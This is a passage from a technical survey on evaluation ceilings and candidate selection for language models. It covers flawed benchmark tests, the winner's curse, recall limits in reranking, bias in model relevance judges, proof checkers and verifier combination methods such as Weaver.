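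These findings are compatible because the share of correct answers that are lucky depends on how often the model also succeeds by reasoning. Suppose a model guesses correctly on 2% of its attempts. If it succeeds by reasoning on another 75%, fewer than 3% of its correct answers are lucky, but if it does so on only 0.2%, about 91% are. Llama-3-8B-Instruct could solve most GSM8K problems, while Pythia-12B could solve very few MATH problems.

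The 91% is also an average over solutions, most of which came from problems the model often solved. Coverage at large k depends on problems with rare successes, and Brown and colleagues had only five GSM8K problems in the lowest group. *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* (2026) measures, on harder problems, how likely a model is to reach the correct answer when it continues from different points in a solution. On very difficult problems, that probability often jumps only near the end, and the study links this pattern almost entirely to correct guesses.

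Reading solutions by hand is slow, so *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) uses a language model to judge the reasoning. Its measure, CoT-Pass@k, uses the same formula as pass@k but counts a sample as correct only if both the answer and the chain of reasoning are correct.

The weak point of CoT-Pass@k is that judge. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) corrupted reasoning chains and found that the judges accepted them almost as often as before. The judges seemed to react mainly to whether the chain agreed with the final answer, and such a judge approves nearly everything when a model's answers are mostly right. Across two generations of models, the average difference between pass@k and CoT-Pass@k fell from 19.7 points to 4.1. This smaller difference is poor evidence that newer models reason better, though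 they may well do so.

### Wrong keys and unreliable tests

While reading the GSM8K solutions, Brown and colleagues found a mistake in the answer key. In the problem, a man loses $5 on one horse race, wins $1 more than twice that on the second, and loses 1.5 times his winnings on the third. He wins $11 and loses $21.50 in total, so his average loss is $3.50 per race. The key gives $3, because its author multiplied 1.5 by 10 instead of 11.

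This error had opposite effects on two models' scores. Llama-3-8B-Instruct sometimes answered $3, so an oracle would have returned a wrong answer and counted it as a success. Llama-3-70B-Instruct never answered $3 in 10,000 attempts, so the oracle counted the problem as unsolved.

Tests can also pass a program on one run and fail it on another. On SWE-bench Lite, Brown and colleagues found inconsistent tests for 34 of the 300 problems (11.3%). For 30 of those, even the benchmark's reference solution sometimes failed. In two problems, the code handles Python sets, which have no fixed order. The reference solutions sort the items, but some of the model's patches don't, so they pass only when the items happen to come out in the expected order.

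An oracle needs only one passing candidate, so the chance of a lucky pass grows with the pool. Suppose every patch for a problem is wrong, but each has a 1% chance of passing the tests. With 250 patches, at least one passes 92% of the time. Brown and colleagues guarded against this by running the flaky tests 11 times on each patch and taking the majority verdict, which such a patch would almost never pass. They also recalculated coverage without the 34 problems that had flaky tests and found a similar trend, so flaky tests don't explain the gain from repeated sampling on that benchmark.

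Tests that reject correct solutions lower the ceiling. CodeContests lists correct solutions for each problem. Of the 122 test problems with listed solutions in Python, 35 had at least one that failed the benchmark's own tests. Some problems allow several correct outputs, but the tests accept only one. Other tests use inputs that violate the problem's constraints, such as zero where the number must be positive.

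More samples can make up for some of these errors. If a test accepts only one of three equally valid outputs and each correct program has a one-in-three chance of producing it, a pool passes 33% of the time with one correct program and 98% of the time with ten. Extra samples help much less when the test requires a detail that a programmer has no reason to include.

### Recent audits of coding benchmarks

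Since 2025, several groups have checked the tests in SWE-bench Verified, which engineers had already screened for bad tests. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) examined patches from three coding systems. The benchmark runs only the test files that the original developers changed when they fixed the issue. When Wang and colleagues ran all the developers' tests, 7.8% of the patches that had passed the benchmark failed.

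The researchers also generated tests to find where each patch behaved differently from the developers' own fix. These tests exposed differences in 29.6% of the passing patches, but a patch that behaves differently isn't necessarily wrong. In a sample of 77, they judged 22 incorrect and 4 correct, and could not decide about the other 51. Extrapolating partly from this small sample, they estimate that weak tests inflated the systems' scores by 6.2 percentage points.

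In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) found a larger effect with stronger tests. They used a language model to write plausible but wrong patches that the existing tests accepted, then new tests that caught them. The new tests rejected 19.8% of previously passing patches from the 30 leading systems (2,184 of 11,041). The top system's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it to fifth place. In one task, 25 patches passed the original tests because those tests used only text passwords, although the code also had to handle passwords stored as numbers.

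Some of the new tests were too strict. Yu, Cao and colleagues inspected all 500 tasks and found 53 with new tests that depended on details of the reference patch. The figures above reflect the corrected tests. Excluding all the new tests for those 53 tasks reduces the number of rejected patches to 1,683, or 15.2%.

*Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, November 2026) looked for the opposite error. Two language models read each task's description and tests, and flagged the task if both judged that the tests could reject a reasonable fix. They flagged 23% of SWE-bench Verified and 35% of the public tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor. The description of one flagged task requires only that a web form not crash when someone enters an enormous year, but the test requires the form to return exactly "0-0-0", which isn't in the description.

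The 30 leading systems solved an average of 31% of the flagged tasks in Verified and 88% of the rest. A language model then loosened the flagged tests, and 61% of 2,186 previously failing patches passed. Accepting all the patches that passed would add 33 to 60 tasks to each system's score, or 6.6 to 12 percentage points. Aggarwal and Hu treat this as an upper bound, because loosening a good test also lets bad patches through. When they forced the model to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the failing patches passed.

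Each of these results could have gone in only one direction. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Patch correctness in automated program repair* that adding tests to a fixed set of patches can only lower the number that pass or leave it unchanged. Loosening tests can only raise that number or leave it unchanged. Evidence about the true score has to come from examining the patches. Yu, Cao and colleagues examined 100 of their rejected patches and attributed 47 to logic errors and 35 to incomplete fixes.

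The audits concern scores from one submitted patch per task, but an oracle runs the same tests on many patches, so wrong ones have more chances to pass. Tests that are too strict can also make the ceiling too low. For 21% of SWE-bench Verified tasks, none of the eight patches from GPT-5.4 nano passed. The tests may have rejected a correct patch for some of these tasks, and a selector that chose it would have received no credit.

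OpenAI reached a similar view of the benchmark's hardest tasks in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). It reviewed 138 tasks that its o3 model failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts, and engineers found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. That share doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose tasks that a strong model often failed.

A model can still pass an unfair test if it has memorized the original fix. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them required a parameter called edit_only, which the task description doesn't specify, and the model's written reasoning included the fact that Django had added it around version 4.1. Such a pass raises the ceiling through memorization, so it is weak evidence of how the model would handle a new bug.

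OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of Pro's tasks are broken. The flaws include overly strict tests, which lower scores, and tests that check too little, which raise them.

### The highest of many noisy scores

Many tasks are graded with a score instead of a pass or fail, such as a program's speed or a rater's opinion of an essay. If the scores could vary randomly if measured again, the highest score in a pool tends to belong to a candidate that was lucky as well as good. This is the winner's curse described earlier for choosing among models.

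In the simplest case, all the candidates are equally good, and each score has independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ. The oracle then gains nothing by choosing, but the candidate it picks looks better than average.

| Equally good candidates | Average apparent gain | Real gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5σ | 0 |
| 100 | 2.5σ | 0 |
| 1,000 | 3.2σ | 0 |

If a model writes 100 equally fast programs and the measured timings have a standard deviation of 2%, the best one will appear about 5% faster than average. Averaging over many problems doesn't remove this error, because timing noise inflates the maximum on every problem.

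Candidates usually differ in quality. Suppose their true quality is also normally distributed, with the same standard deviation σ as the noise. Among 100 candidates, the highest measured score is about 3.5σ above the average, but the best candidate's true quality is about 2.5σ above it. The candidate with the highest measured score has a true quality about 1.8σ above average. The reported ceiling is therefore too high, and the selected candidate is worse than the best one.

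The remedy is to choose a candidate using the first set of measurements and then measure it again on fresh data. The new measurement was not used to choose the candidate, so on average it gives the candidate's true quality, which is zero gain in the first example and 1.8σ in the second. The second result is an unbiased estimate of what the selection achieved, although a noiseless oracle would reach 2.5σ.

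Only the chosen candidate needs fresh measurements, so few are required. Measuring all 100 candidates four times would take 300 extra measurements and halve the noise, but the apparent gain in the first example would still be 1.25σ. Averaging 16 fresh measurements of the winner would remove the bias and estimate its quality with a standard error of σ/4.

The new data must play no part in choosing the winner. If a developer rejects the winner after a disappointing second score and tries the runner-up, the second set of measurements is now part of the selection, and the final estimate needs a third set. The same applies to tests. Wu, Feng and colleagues describe an experiment in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet's patches first had to pass model-written tests. Of the 229 patches that passed, 50 (21.8%) failed the benchmark's withheld tests. After the system revised its patches using the same model-written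 tests, 251 passed them, but 64 of those (25.5%) failed the withheld tests.

Repeating a measurement can remove only errors that change between runs. A second timing run can expose a lucky result, but the same incomplete tests will accept the same wrong program again. Catching that program takes new test inputs or a person who checks it against what it was supposed to do.

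## Ranking tests in which the right item is always in the list

Search engines and online shops draw their candidates from existing items rather than having a model write them. Running a language model on every item in a catalogue would take too much computation, so a fast retriever picks perhaps 100 candidates and a slower model, the reranker, puts them in order. In recommendation, the retriever often uses collaborative filtering, which suggests items chosen by people with similar histories.

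Studies of these systems use the right answer in two of the ways described earlier. An oracle reranker perfectly orders the items the retriever found, while an injection test adds the right item to the list, which an ordinary model then ranks.

In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Rankers for Recommender Systems* (2023), Hou, Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 a person's viewing history and a list of 20 films. One was the film the person had rated next, and the other 19 were chosen at random. With the best of three prompts, the model put the right film first 21.8% of the time, compared with 5% for a random order. Because every list included the right film, that figure doesn't measure how often a real service's list would include it. Hou and colleagues also tested models on lists from real retrievers.

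### The recall ceiling

Ranking studies often use normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG), which gives more credit to relevant items near the top. A relevant item at rank r earns 1/log₂(r + 1), and the score is the total credit divided by the highest possible total. NDCG@10 counts only the first ten places. If each user has one relevant item, the highest possible total is 1, so the score depends only on that item's rank.

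| Rank of the relevant item | NDCG@10 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.29 |
| 11 or lower, or not retrieved | 0 |

In most of Wang's experiments, the relevant item is the last one in each user's history, which the system doesn't see. Recall is then the share of users whose held-out item is among the candidates. The recall ceiling follows in three steps:

- If the retriever missed the item, no reranker can place it, so the score for that user is 0.
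- If the retriever found the item, the score is at most 1.
- The average score therefore equals recall multiplied by the average score among users whose item was found, and it cannot exceed recall.

Suppose a reranker averages 0.60 on lists that always contain the right item, but the retriever finds that item for only 3% of users. If the reranker orders real lists equally well, it will average 0.03 × 0.60 = 0.018. Even a perfect reranker would average only 0.03, which is the retriever's recall. The same bound applies to generated candidates, with coverage in place of recall. *LUCid* (2026) derives a version for systems that search a user's past chats.

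A reranker is limited by the recall of the list it receives. Wang's retriever found 100 candidates, but most of the language models received only the first 30. The other 70 stayed below those in their original order, so they could not reach the top ten. On Amazon's Beauty category, recall was 8.2% at 100 candidates and 3.2% at 30.

When a user has several relevant items, the ceiling can be higher than recall. If a user has five and the retriever finds two, recall is 40%, but ranking those two first gives an NDCG@10 of 0.55, because NDCG gives the most weight to the top positions.

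### Scores with and without injection

Wang measured recall on six categories of Amazon products, the MovieLens film ratings and a news dataset called MIND. Recall ranged from 2% to 19% with 100 candidates. Better retrievers helped only a little on the three main Amazon datasets. The best method found 12.3% of the held-out items on Beauty, 4.8% on Movies and 3.1% on Electronics.

Wang then had Gemma3-4B rank candidates for 500 users per dataset, with and without injection.

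| | Beauty | Movies | Electronics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items in the catalogue | 1,416 | 53,709 | 28,981 |
| Recall at 100 candidates | 8.2% | 3.0% | 2.2% |
| NDCG@10, right item injected | 0.086 | 0.104 | 0.097 |
| NDCG@10, real retrieval | 0.0065 | 0.0067 | 0.0050 |
| Fall | 92.4% | 93.5% | 94.9% |

The retriever missed the right item for 91.8%, 97.1% and 97.8% of users on the three datasets. If the model had ordered both kinds of list equally well, its score would have fallen by the same percentages. The actual falls were close to that on Beauty and somewhat smaller on the other two. The missing items alone are enough to explain the drop, with no loss of ranking ability.

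The injected scores are also low, only about twice the 0.045 that a random order of 100 items including the right one would average. The Electronics products had catalogue codes instead of titles, which gave the model almost nothing to judge them by. It still scored higher there than on Beauty, so at least some of the injected score probably doesn't come from understanding the products.

### Ceiling utilisation

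Low recall explains the low scores, but not why reranking failed to improve on the retriever's own order. Wang tried language models with 4 billion to 671 billion parameters, rankers trained on other users' choices, and a fine-tuned Llama model. On the three main datasets, no reranker beat the retriever's order by a statistically significant margin.

Wang reports each reranker's score as a share of the ceiling for the items it saw, and calls this ceiling utilisation. The table shows some of the results on Beauty. The last column gives the average utilisation of a random order, which follows from the NDCG formula.

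| Method | Items seen | NDCG@10 | Ceiling | Utilisation | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retriever's own order | 100 | 0.0051 | 0.0823 | 6.1% | 4.5% |
| LambdaMART, a trained ranker | 100 | 0.0086 | 0.0823 | 10.4% | 4.5% |
| Fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B | 100 | 0.0078 | 0.0823 | 9.4% | 4.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 30 | 0.0051 | 0.0321 | 15.7% | 15.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3, 671B | 30 | 0.0016 | 0.0321 | 4.9% | 15.1% |

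Every method achieved less than 16% of its ceiling, but the percentages are hard to compare between methods that saw different numbers of items. Qwen3-8B had the highest utilisation, but its score was the same as the retriever's, and a random order of its 30 items would have scored about as well. There is stronger evidence that LambdaMART learned something, because its utilisation was more than twice that of a random order.

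These figures come from very few users. The held-out item was among the first 30 candidates for about 16 of the 500 users and among the full 100 for about 41. On Movies and Electronics, only five or six users had the item in the first 30, so Wang reports utilisation only for Beauty.

Lengthening the candidate list from 10 to 200 items raised recall on Beauty from 0.8% to 12.9%, and with it the highest score a reranker could reach, but GPT-4o-mini's NDCG@10 fell from 0.0044 to 0.0023. None of these scores differed significantly from the retriever's 0.0051. Giving the model the retriever's rank and score for each item helped, mainly because the model then changed the order less. More reasoning didn't help. On Movies, DeepSeek-V4-Pro with thinking turned on scored 43% below the retriever's order, a significant loss.

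An earlier version of the paper reported large gains for trained rankers on three other Amazon categories. Wang traced the gains to users who appeared in both the training and test data. On Toys, LambdaMART scored 0.080 for the 200 users whose held-out items it had trained on and 0.0064 for 300 others. The gains disappeared once Wang separated the two groups.

### Limits of the study and a use for injection

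Every reranker scores zero for 92–97% of users, so comparing two of them depends on only 15 to 40 users, and Wang makes no claim about small improvements. The datasets are research samples that lack the viewing times and contextual signals industrial systems use. A company with much better retrieval would also have a higher ceiling. Counting only one held-out item as correct is strict, since a user might have liked several other items. When Wang counted each user's last five items instead, recall on the three main datasets rose only slightly, to between 2.8% and 9.2%.

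Wang defends injection tests as a way to compare rerankers. Because the right item is always in the list, every reranker can succeed on every user, so differences in ordering show up with far fewer users. On Movies, two prompts scored 0.081 and 0.054 with injection. With real retrieval, all the prompts scored 0.004 or less, and the differences were not significant. Wang recommends publishing the injected score alongside the realistic score and the recall.

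Even a comparison between rerankers can depend on where the experimenter puts the injected item. Hou and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 ranked the right item much worse when it appeared near the end of the list. Ranking three shuffled copies of the list and merging the results improved the scores. The other items also affect the scores, because random products are usually easier to reject than ones a retriever chose for that user. A more realistic injection test would put the right item at a random position among candidates the retriever found.

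### When retrieval finds most of the right items

When recall is high, poor ordering can be a larger problem than missing items. In *TRIAD*, Wu, Ju and colleagues (2026) tested image search with requests such as a vest like the one pictured, but sleeveless and not white. For each request, a retriever chose 30 items from a prepared pool of 1,000, and an 8-billion-parameter reranker reordered them. The score is mean average precision. For each right item in the list, it calculates the share of items up to and including that position that are right, then averages those shares, counting zero for any right item that is missing.

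| Task | Right items among the 30 | Retriever | Reranker | Oracle | Net capture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broader concepts for an image | 86.5% | 0.494 | 0.607 | 0.868 | 30% |
| Images for a concept | 86.9% | 0.637 | 0.674 | 0.877 | 15% |
| Fashion, single request | 88.4% | 0.508 | 0.566 | 0.887 | 15% |
| Cars, single request | 65.7% | 0.230 | 0.327 | 0.663 | 22% |
| Fashion, conversation | 89.1% | 0.454 | 0.516 | 0.894 | 14% |
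| Cars, conversation | 61.6% | 0.177 | 0.258 | 0.623 | 18% |

Wu, Ju and colleagues report that the reranker reached 41–77% of the oracle's score. Much of that came from the retriever's own order, and the reranker achieved only 14–30% of the possible gain over that order. On four of the six tasks, the reranker's ordering errors lowered the score more than items missing from the 30 candidates did. On the two car tasks, the two problems lowered it about equally.

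This reranker improved on the retriever in all six tasks, unlike Wang's. The conditions were much easier, since choosing 30 items from 1,000 is far less selective than choosing 100 from 53,709. The requests also described what the person wanted, whereas a shop's reranker has to predict a purchase from past ones.

### Damaged oracle rankings as a test of model judges

Experimenters can also use an oracle ranking to test the judge that scores it, because they know in advance how good the ranking is. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (Balog, Metzler and Qin, 2025) used 97 queries from the 2019 and 2020 Deep Learning tracks of TREC, a series of public search evaluations. Human assessors had graded passages for each query from 0 to 3. BM25, a method based on matching words, retrieved 100 passages per query, and every reranker reordered those.

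The oracle ranking called Perfect sorts the passages by their human grades. Balog and colleagues then made worse versions of it by swapping passages. Swap[1] exchanges the first passage with the last, Swap[2] exchanges the second with the second-last, and Swap[1,2] makes both exchanges. Errors near the top lower NDCG the most. The table gives NDCG@10 on the 2019 queries, first with the human grades and then with grades from Gemini 1.5 Pro.

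| Ranking | Human grades | Gemini 1.5 Pro's grades |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.506 | 0.712 |
| Seven language-model rerankers | 0.673–0.747 | 0.881–0.947 |
| Perfect | 0.892 | 0.864 |
| Swap[3] | 0.824 | 0.827 |
| Swap[2] | 0.814 | 0.814 |
| Swap[1] | 0.803 | 0.836 |
| Swap[2,3] | 0.739 | 0.771 |
| Swap[1,2] | 0.713 | 0.783 |

The Perfect ranker scores 0.892 instead of 1 on the human grades because BM25 missed some relevant passages. No reordering of the same passages can beat it on those grades, but with Gemini as the judge, all seven language-model rerankers scored higher, both here and on the 2020 queries. Balog and colleagues conclude that model judges are biased towards rankers built on language models. A preference for machine-written text can't explain this, since every ranking used the same passages. Rewriting the passages with another Gemini model also left Perfect's score almost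 unchanged.

The reversal alone doesn't prove that Gemini was wrong. Perfect comes first on the human grades because Balog and colleagues built it from them, and a second group of assessors might have graded some passages differently. Meng, Mo and colleagues (2026) give better evidence of bias in *Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges*. They turned eight rerankers into judges and had them score one another. Each judge tended to rate its own reranker highest, followed by others from the same family, so they can't all be right about which is best.

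The damaged rankings also show how well a judge detects small differences. On the human grades, every difference between the six oracle rankings was statistically significant. Gemini 1.5 Pro put 12 of the 15 pairs in the right order on the 2019 queries and 14 on the 2020 queries. Its grades also made the differences smaller. The gap between Perfect and Swap[1,2] in 2019 was 0.179 on the human grades and 0.081 on Gemini's, partly because Gemini graded weak passages more generously. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) finds the same generosity in several open models, but less of it when they give yes-or-no labels instead of grades.

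With BM25 and the language-model rerankers included, the correlation Balog and colleagues report implies that Gemini ordered only 49 of 91 pairs correctly on the 2019 data, barely better than chance. Gemini also scored a reranker built on its sibling model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, significantly higher than one built on Google's FLAN-UL2, although the human grades showed no significant difference between the two.

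These judges are several generations old, and newer ones may agree with people more often. Even so, if a judge's labels serve as the truth, the judge becomes a ceiling on measured performance, as Soboroff (2025) points out in *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments*. A search system that was right where the judge was wrong would lose points.

*A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (Upadhyay, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) concludes that automatic labels can replace manual ones for measuring how well whole systems perform. But *Limitations of Automatic Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (Otero, Parapar and Barreiro, 2024) found that such labels ranked the best systems unfairly and produced many false claims of significant differences. Both can be true, because a judge can tell a poor system from a good one more easily than it can tell two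 good ones apart. A developer who needs to compare two good systems can first create deliberately worsened rankings for a few human-labelled queries and check whether the judge puts them in the right order.

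## Which deployable scorers come close to the ceiling

A model judge estimates whether a candidate is right by reading it. Some tasks allow a more direct check, such as running a program, and in formal mathematics the check is good enough for a working system to reach the ceiling. With less reliable scorers, net capture varies widely. Figures from different experiments are only roughly comparable, because the candidate pools differ in size and difficulty, and the baseline may be a first sample, a random pick or a vote.

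### Proof checkers

Lean is a language for writing mathematical statements and proofs. A small program called the kernel checks that every step of a proof follows from the rules of logic. A language model can write many attempted proofs of one statement, and the system returns the first one the kernel accepts.

A proof assistant's kernel accepts only correct proofs, so no wrong candidate passes. It also accepts every complete and correct proof, unless the check runs out of time or memory. The system therefore succeeds whenever the pool contains a proof. Its accuracy equals coverage, its net capture is 100%, and it needs no answer key. It returns a correct proof even if only one of 1,000 attempts is correct, whereas an answer that rare would almost never win a vote.

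Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025), in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, note that with a perfect verifier, Llama 3.1 8B can match the 70B version and GPT-4o on MATH-500 and MiniF2F, a set of formal competition problems. Only the MiniF2F result carries over to new problems, because Lean can verify the proofs, while a perfect verifier for MATH-500 needs the answers. They add that Lean cannot process every mathematical proof. Someone must first translate an ordinary written proof into the formal language.

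The kernel checks the formal statement, which may differ from what its author meant. Suppose someone translates the remainder puzzle into Lean but leaves out the word "smallest". Lean will accept a proof that 121 is a solution, the same false positive that the visible test accepted. Contradictory assumptions are worse, because every conclusion follows from them, including false ones. This would happen if the translation assumed a number strictly between 1 and 60 that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, 5 and 6, since no such number exists. Lean's conventions, such as defining 3 − 5 as 0 for natural numbers, can also surprise a newcomer.

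A person therefore has to read the statement and the definitions it uses, but not the proof. Doing this before the search starts is safest. If a model also writes the formal statement, a system that tries 20 translations and keeps whichever it can prove will favor translations that are accidentally too easy. The reviewer should also check which axioms the proof uses, because Lean lets users add their own and leave gaps marked with a placeholder.

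### Repairing software with tests and model judges

Few software projects have a formal specification, so repair systems mostly rely on tests, and someone has to write the tests for a newly reported bug. In *CodeMonkeys* (Ehrlich, Brown and colleagues, 2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote both the tests and the bug fixes.

For each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, their system made ten separate attempts. In each attempt, the model wrote a script to reproduce the bug, then edited the code, and revised both after seeing what happened when the script ran. The system then chose among the ten edits in two stages:

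- It ran all ten scripts on all ten edits and kept the three edits that passed the most scripts.
- The model compared those three. It could write new tests to tell them apart and see the results before choosing.

The model did worse than the scripts alone when it chose among all ten edits, but better when it chose among the filtered top three. The complete procedure solved 57.4% of the tasks. A random pick from the same edits would have solved 45.8% and an oracle 69.8%, so the procedure achieved about half of the possible gain over random selection.

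The table compares this result with others on SWE-bench Verified. The baseline is the average accuracy of a single candidate.

| Candidate pool | Baseline | Selector | Ceiling | Net capture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten edits by CodeMonkeys (2025) | 45.8% | 57.4% | 69.8% | 48% |
| One edit from each of five systems (2025) | 60.9% | 66.2% | 80.8% | 27% |
| Eight patches by GPT-5.4 nano (2026) | 67.0% | 76.4% | 79.0% | 78% |
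| One patch from each of three models (2026) | 76.1% | 78.2% | 84.4% | 25% |

The 78% in the third row, the best result in the table, comes from the selector of Sunkaraneni and colleagues, described earlier. This doesn't show that their selector is better than the others, because each selector chose from a different pool, and theirs did much worse on patches from Qwen3.6-27B.

The two mixed pools have the highest ceilings and the lowest net captures. Different systems tend to solve different tasks, which raises the ceiling. But a correct patch may then be the only one in its pool, so agreement among candidates helps the selector less. Ehrlich and colleagues also skipped the filtering stage on their mixed pool because it had only five edits per task.

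With a mixed pool, a developer could also use the best system every time. The best of the five systems in the second row solved 62.8% of the tasks, and the best of the three models in the last row, Claude Opus 4.5, solved 76.8%. Net capture falls to 19% and 18% when measured from those baselines. In the last row, the gain over Claude Opus 4.5 was only seven tasks out of 500 and required running three models on every task. *A Single Patch Is Not Enough* (2026), which combines patches from different sources, doesn't count the best single source as a deployable selector, because a developer would have to know in advance which source was best.

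CodeMonkeys cost about $2,292 for all 500 tasks, or $4.58 per task. Writing the edits accounted for $1,366 of this. The final selection stage cost only $132, but that excludes the $440 spent writing the first versions of the scripts, which also guided the edits.

Ehrlich and colleagues could spend that budget on more attempts or on more rounds of revision within each attempt. Past the first few rounds, plans with similar costs reached similar coverage. Equal coverage doesn't guarantee equal accuracy, because selection gets harder with more attempts and isn't needed when there is only one.

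### Filtering with a few tests before ranking

Running a full set of tests on every candidate can take longer than generating the candidates. In *Pareto Optimal Code Generation*, Orlanski, Roberts and colleagues (2026) tried to save time by running a few tests first and ranking only the survivors. For each CodeContests problem, they drew 128 programs from Qwen 2.5 Coder 7B and estimated accuracy for pools of 64. The vote in the table counts programs that are identical after automatic formatting, and net capture uses that vote as its baseline.

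| Scorer | Accuracy | Net capture | Programs checked per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote | 2.55% | – | 64,778 |
| Reward model alone | 6.34% | 21% | 23 |
| 10 tests, then vote | 17.12% | 80% | 121 |
| 10 tests, then reward model | 18.06% | 86% | 66 |
| All tests (the ceiling) | 20.69% | 100% | 3 |

Most of the improvement came from the tests. The 1.5-billion-parameter reward model, trained on programs that had passed or failed their tests, recovered only a fifth of the gap by itself. It often gave high scores to programs with tiny errors, such as "/" (ordinary division) in place of "//" (division that rounds down to a whole number). These programs look almost the same as correct ones, but running a single test can reveal the error.

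After ten tests, the reward model added 0.94 points over the vote with this generator and 2.27 points with a 14-billion-parameter one. On HumanEval, it lowered accuracy from 92.46% to 90.05%. A developer who can already run ten tests may therefore gain little from a reward model.

The 86% is not comparable with the software-repair results, because the ten tests came from the suite that graded the programs. A correct program could never fail them, and a wrong program that passed them had already passed part of the official grading. The experiment matches the situation of a developer who has a complete but slow test suite. At January 2026 cloud prices, the full suite cost $28 per 100,000 programs, while ten tests followed by the reward model cost at most $2.40.

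Orlanski and colleagues also suggest that future work could run a few tests on every program and the full suite only on those that pass. Because a program that fails any test is wrong, this would return a correct program whenever running the full suite on every program would. On CodeContests, ten tests removed 90% to 97% of the programs, so the full suite would be needed for only the remaining 3% to 10%.

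### Combining weak verifiers

Many questions have no tests to run, but developers can score responses to them with reward models and model judges. A single scorer of this kind may recover little of the gap. Saad-Falcon and colleagues drew 100 responses per question from Llama 3.3 70B and compared several scorers with Weaver, their method for combining many verifiers. The table shows averages over four benchmarks: MATH-500, GPQA Diamond, MMLU-Pro and the college-level questions of MMLU, an older multiple-choice test.

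| Scorer | Accuracy | Net capture |
|---|---|---|
| First response | 68.4% | – |
| Average of ten reward models | 69.1% | 3% |
| Majority vote | 72.2% | 16% |
| Top reward model on a public leaderboard | 72.7% | 18% |
| Weaver | 87.7% | 82% |
| Oracle | 91.9% | 100% |

Averaging ten reward models barely helped, because it gives bad ones as much influence as good ones. Weaver starts with 33 reward models and judges and estimates how reliable each is:

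- It turns every verifier's score into a vote to accept or reject, and drops verifiers that look too unreliable.
- It estimates how often each remaining verifier accepts correct responses (t) and wrong ones (f).
- It uses these rates to calculate the probability that each response is correct, and returns the response with the highest probability.

It can estimate the rates almost without labelled answers because agreement between verifiers carries information. Let π be the share of responses that are correct. If two verifiers make independent errors, both accept a response with probability

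π × t₁ × t₂ + (1 − π) × f₁ × f₂

Weaver can measure how often two verifiers both accept a response without knowing which responses are correct. It can also measure each verifier's overall acceptance rate, which should equal πt + (1 − π)f, where π is the fraction of responses that are correct, t is the rate at which the verifier accepts correct responses, and f is the rate at which it accepts incorrect ones. With 33 verifiers, there are 528 pairs and only 66 unknown rates, so Weaver looks for the rates that best fit all the observed frequencies.

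Each vote to accept then multiplies the odds that a response is correct by t/f, as with a single verifier, so votes from more reliable verifiers count for more. An accept vote from a verifier that accepts 90% of correct responses and 30% of wrong ones triples the odds, while one from a verifier that accepts 80% and 70% raises them by only 14%.

Weaver needs labels only to estimate π. Saad-Falcon and colleagues used 1% of each test set, or about five to ten questions. That is too few to learn the verifiers' weights directly. When they trained a weighted combination on 1% of the labels instead of all of them, accuracy dropped by 20.1% on average.

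Weaver's weakness is that it assumes judges err independently. If several judges make the same error, Weaver counts their agreement as separate pieces of evidence and puts too much confidence in the wrong response. Judges often share errors, as they did in Iyengar's experiment. Even so, Weaver's net capture was 75% on MATH-500, 77% on GPQA Diamond and 92% on each of the other two benchmarks.

Saad-Falcon and colleagues also tried fitting a separate Weaver model to each difficulty level, grouping questions by the observed ratio of correct to wrong responses. Calculating that ratio requires the correct answers, so for new questions a developer would have to estimate difficulty another way or skip the grouping.

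Running all the verifiers on 100 responses to one question took 35.35 exaFLOPs of compute (an exaFLOP is a billion billion arithmetic operations). To reduce this, Saad-Falcon and colleagues trained a 400-million-parameter model to imitate Weaver's scores. They report that it kept about 98% of Weaver's accuracy and reduced the total to 1.01 exaFLOPs. They also report a 99.97% reduction in compute, although these two totals imply 97%. The figures would be consistent if both totals included generating the responses and the 99.97% covered verification alone.

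A trained scorer can also use little compute from the start. Kim, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers*, trained a small network that compares the generator's internal activations for each final answer across all the candidates and estimates each answer's chance of being correct. It scores 16 solutions in 0.006 seconds, while a language model that reads the solutions and picks one takes about 130 seconds.

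That speed requires much more labelled data than Weaver uses. Kim and colleagues trained the network on graded answers to problems from DeepMath-103K, a large mathematics collection. The network also needs the generator's activations, which companies that sell access to their models usually don't provide. With 64 candidates per problem from a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the network was right on 58.7% of problems from the AMC 12, an American school contest. The best competing scorer, a 7-billion-parameter reward model, was right on 55.2%. The comparison doesn't include the ceiling, so it doesn't give a net capture.

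### Finer scores from a single model

A model judge usually returns only its most probable rating, which hides the probabilities it assigns to other ratings. Suppose a judge rates two programs out of 5. For program A, it assigns a 60% probability to a rating of 5 and 40% to a rating of 4. For program B, the probabilities are 90% and 10%. The judge returns a 5 for both programs, but their probability-weighted average ratings are 4.6 and 4.9.

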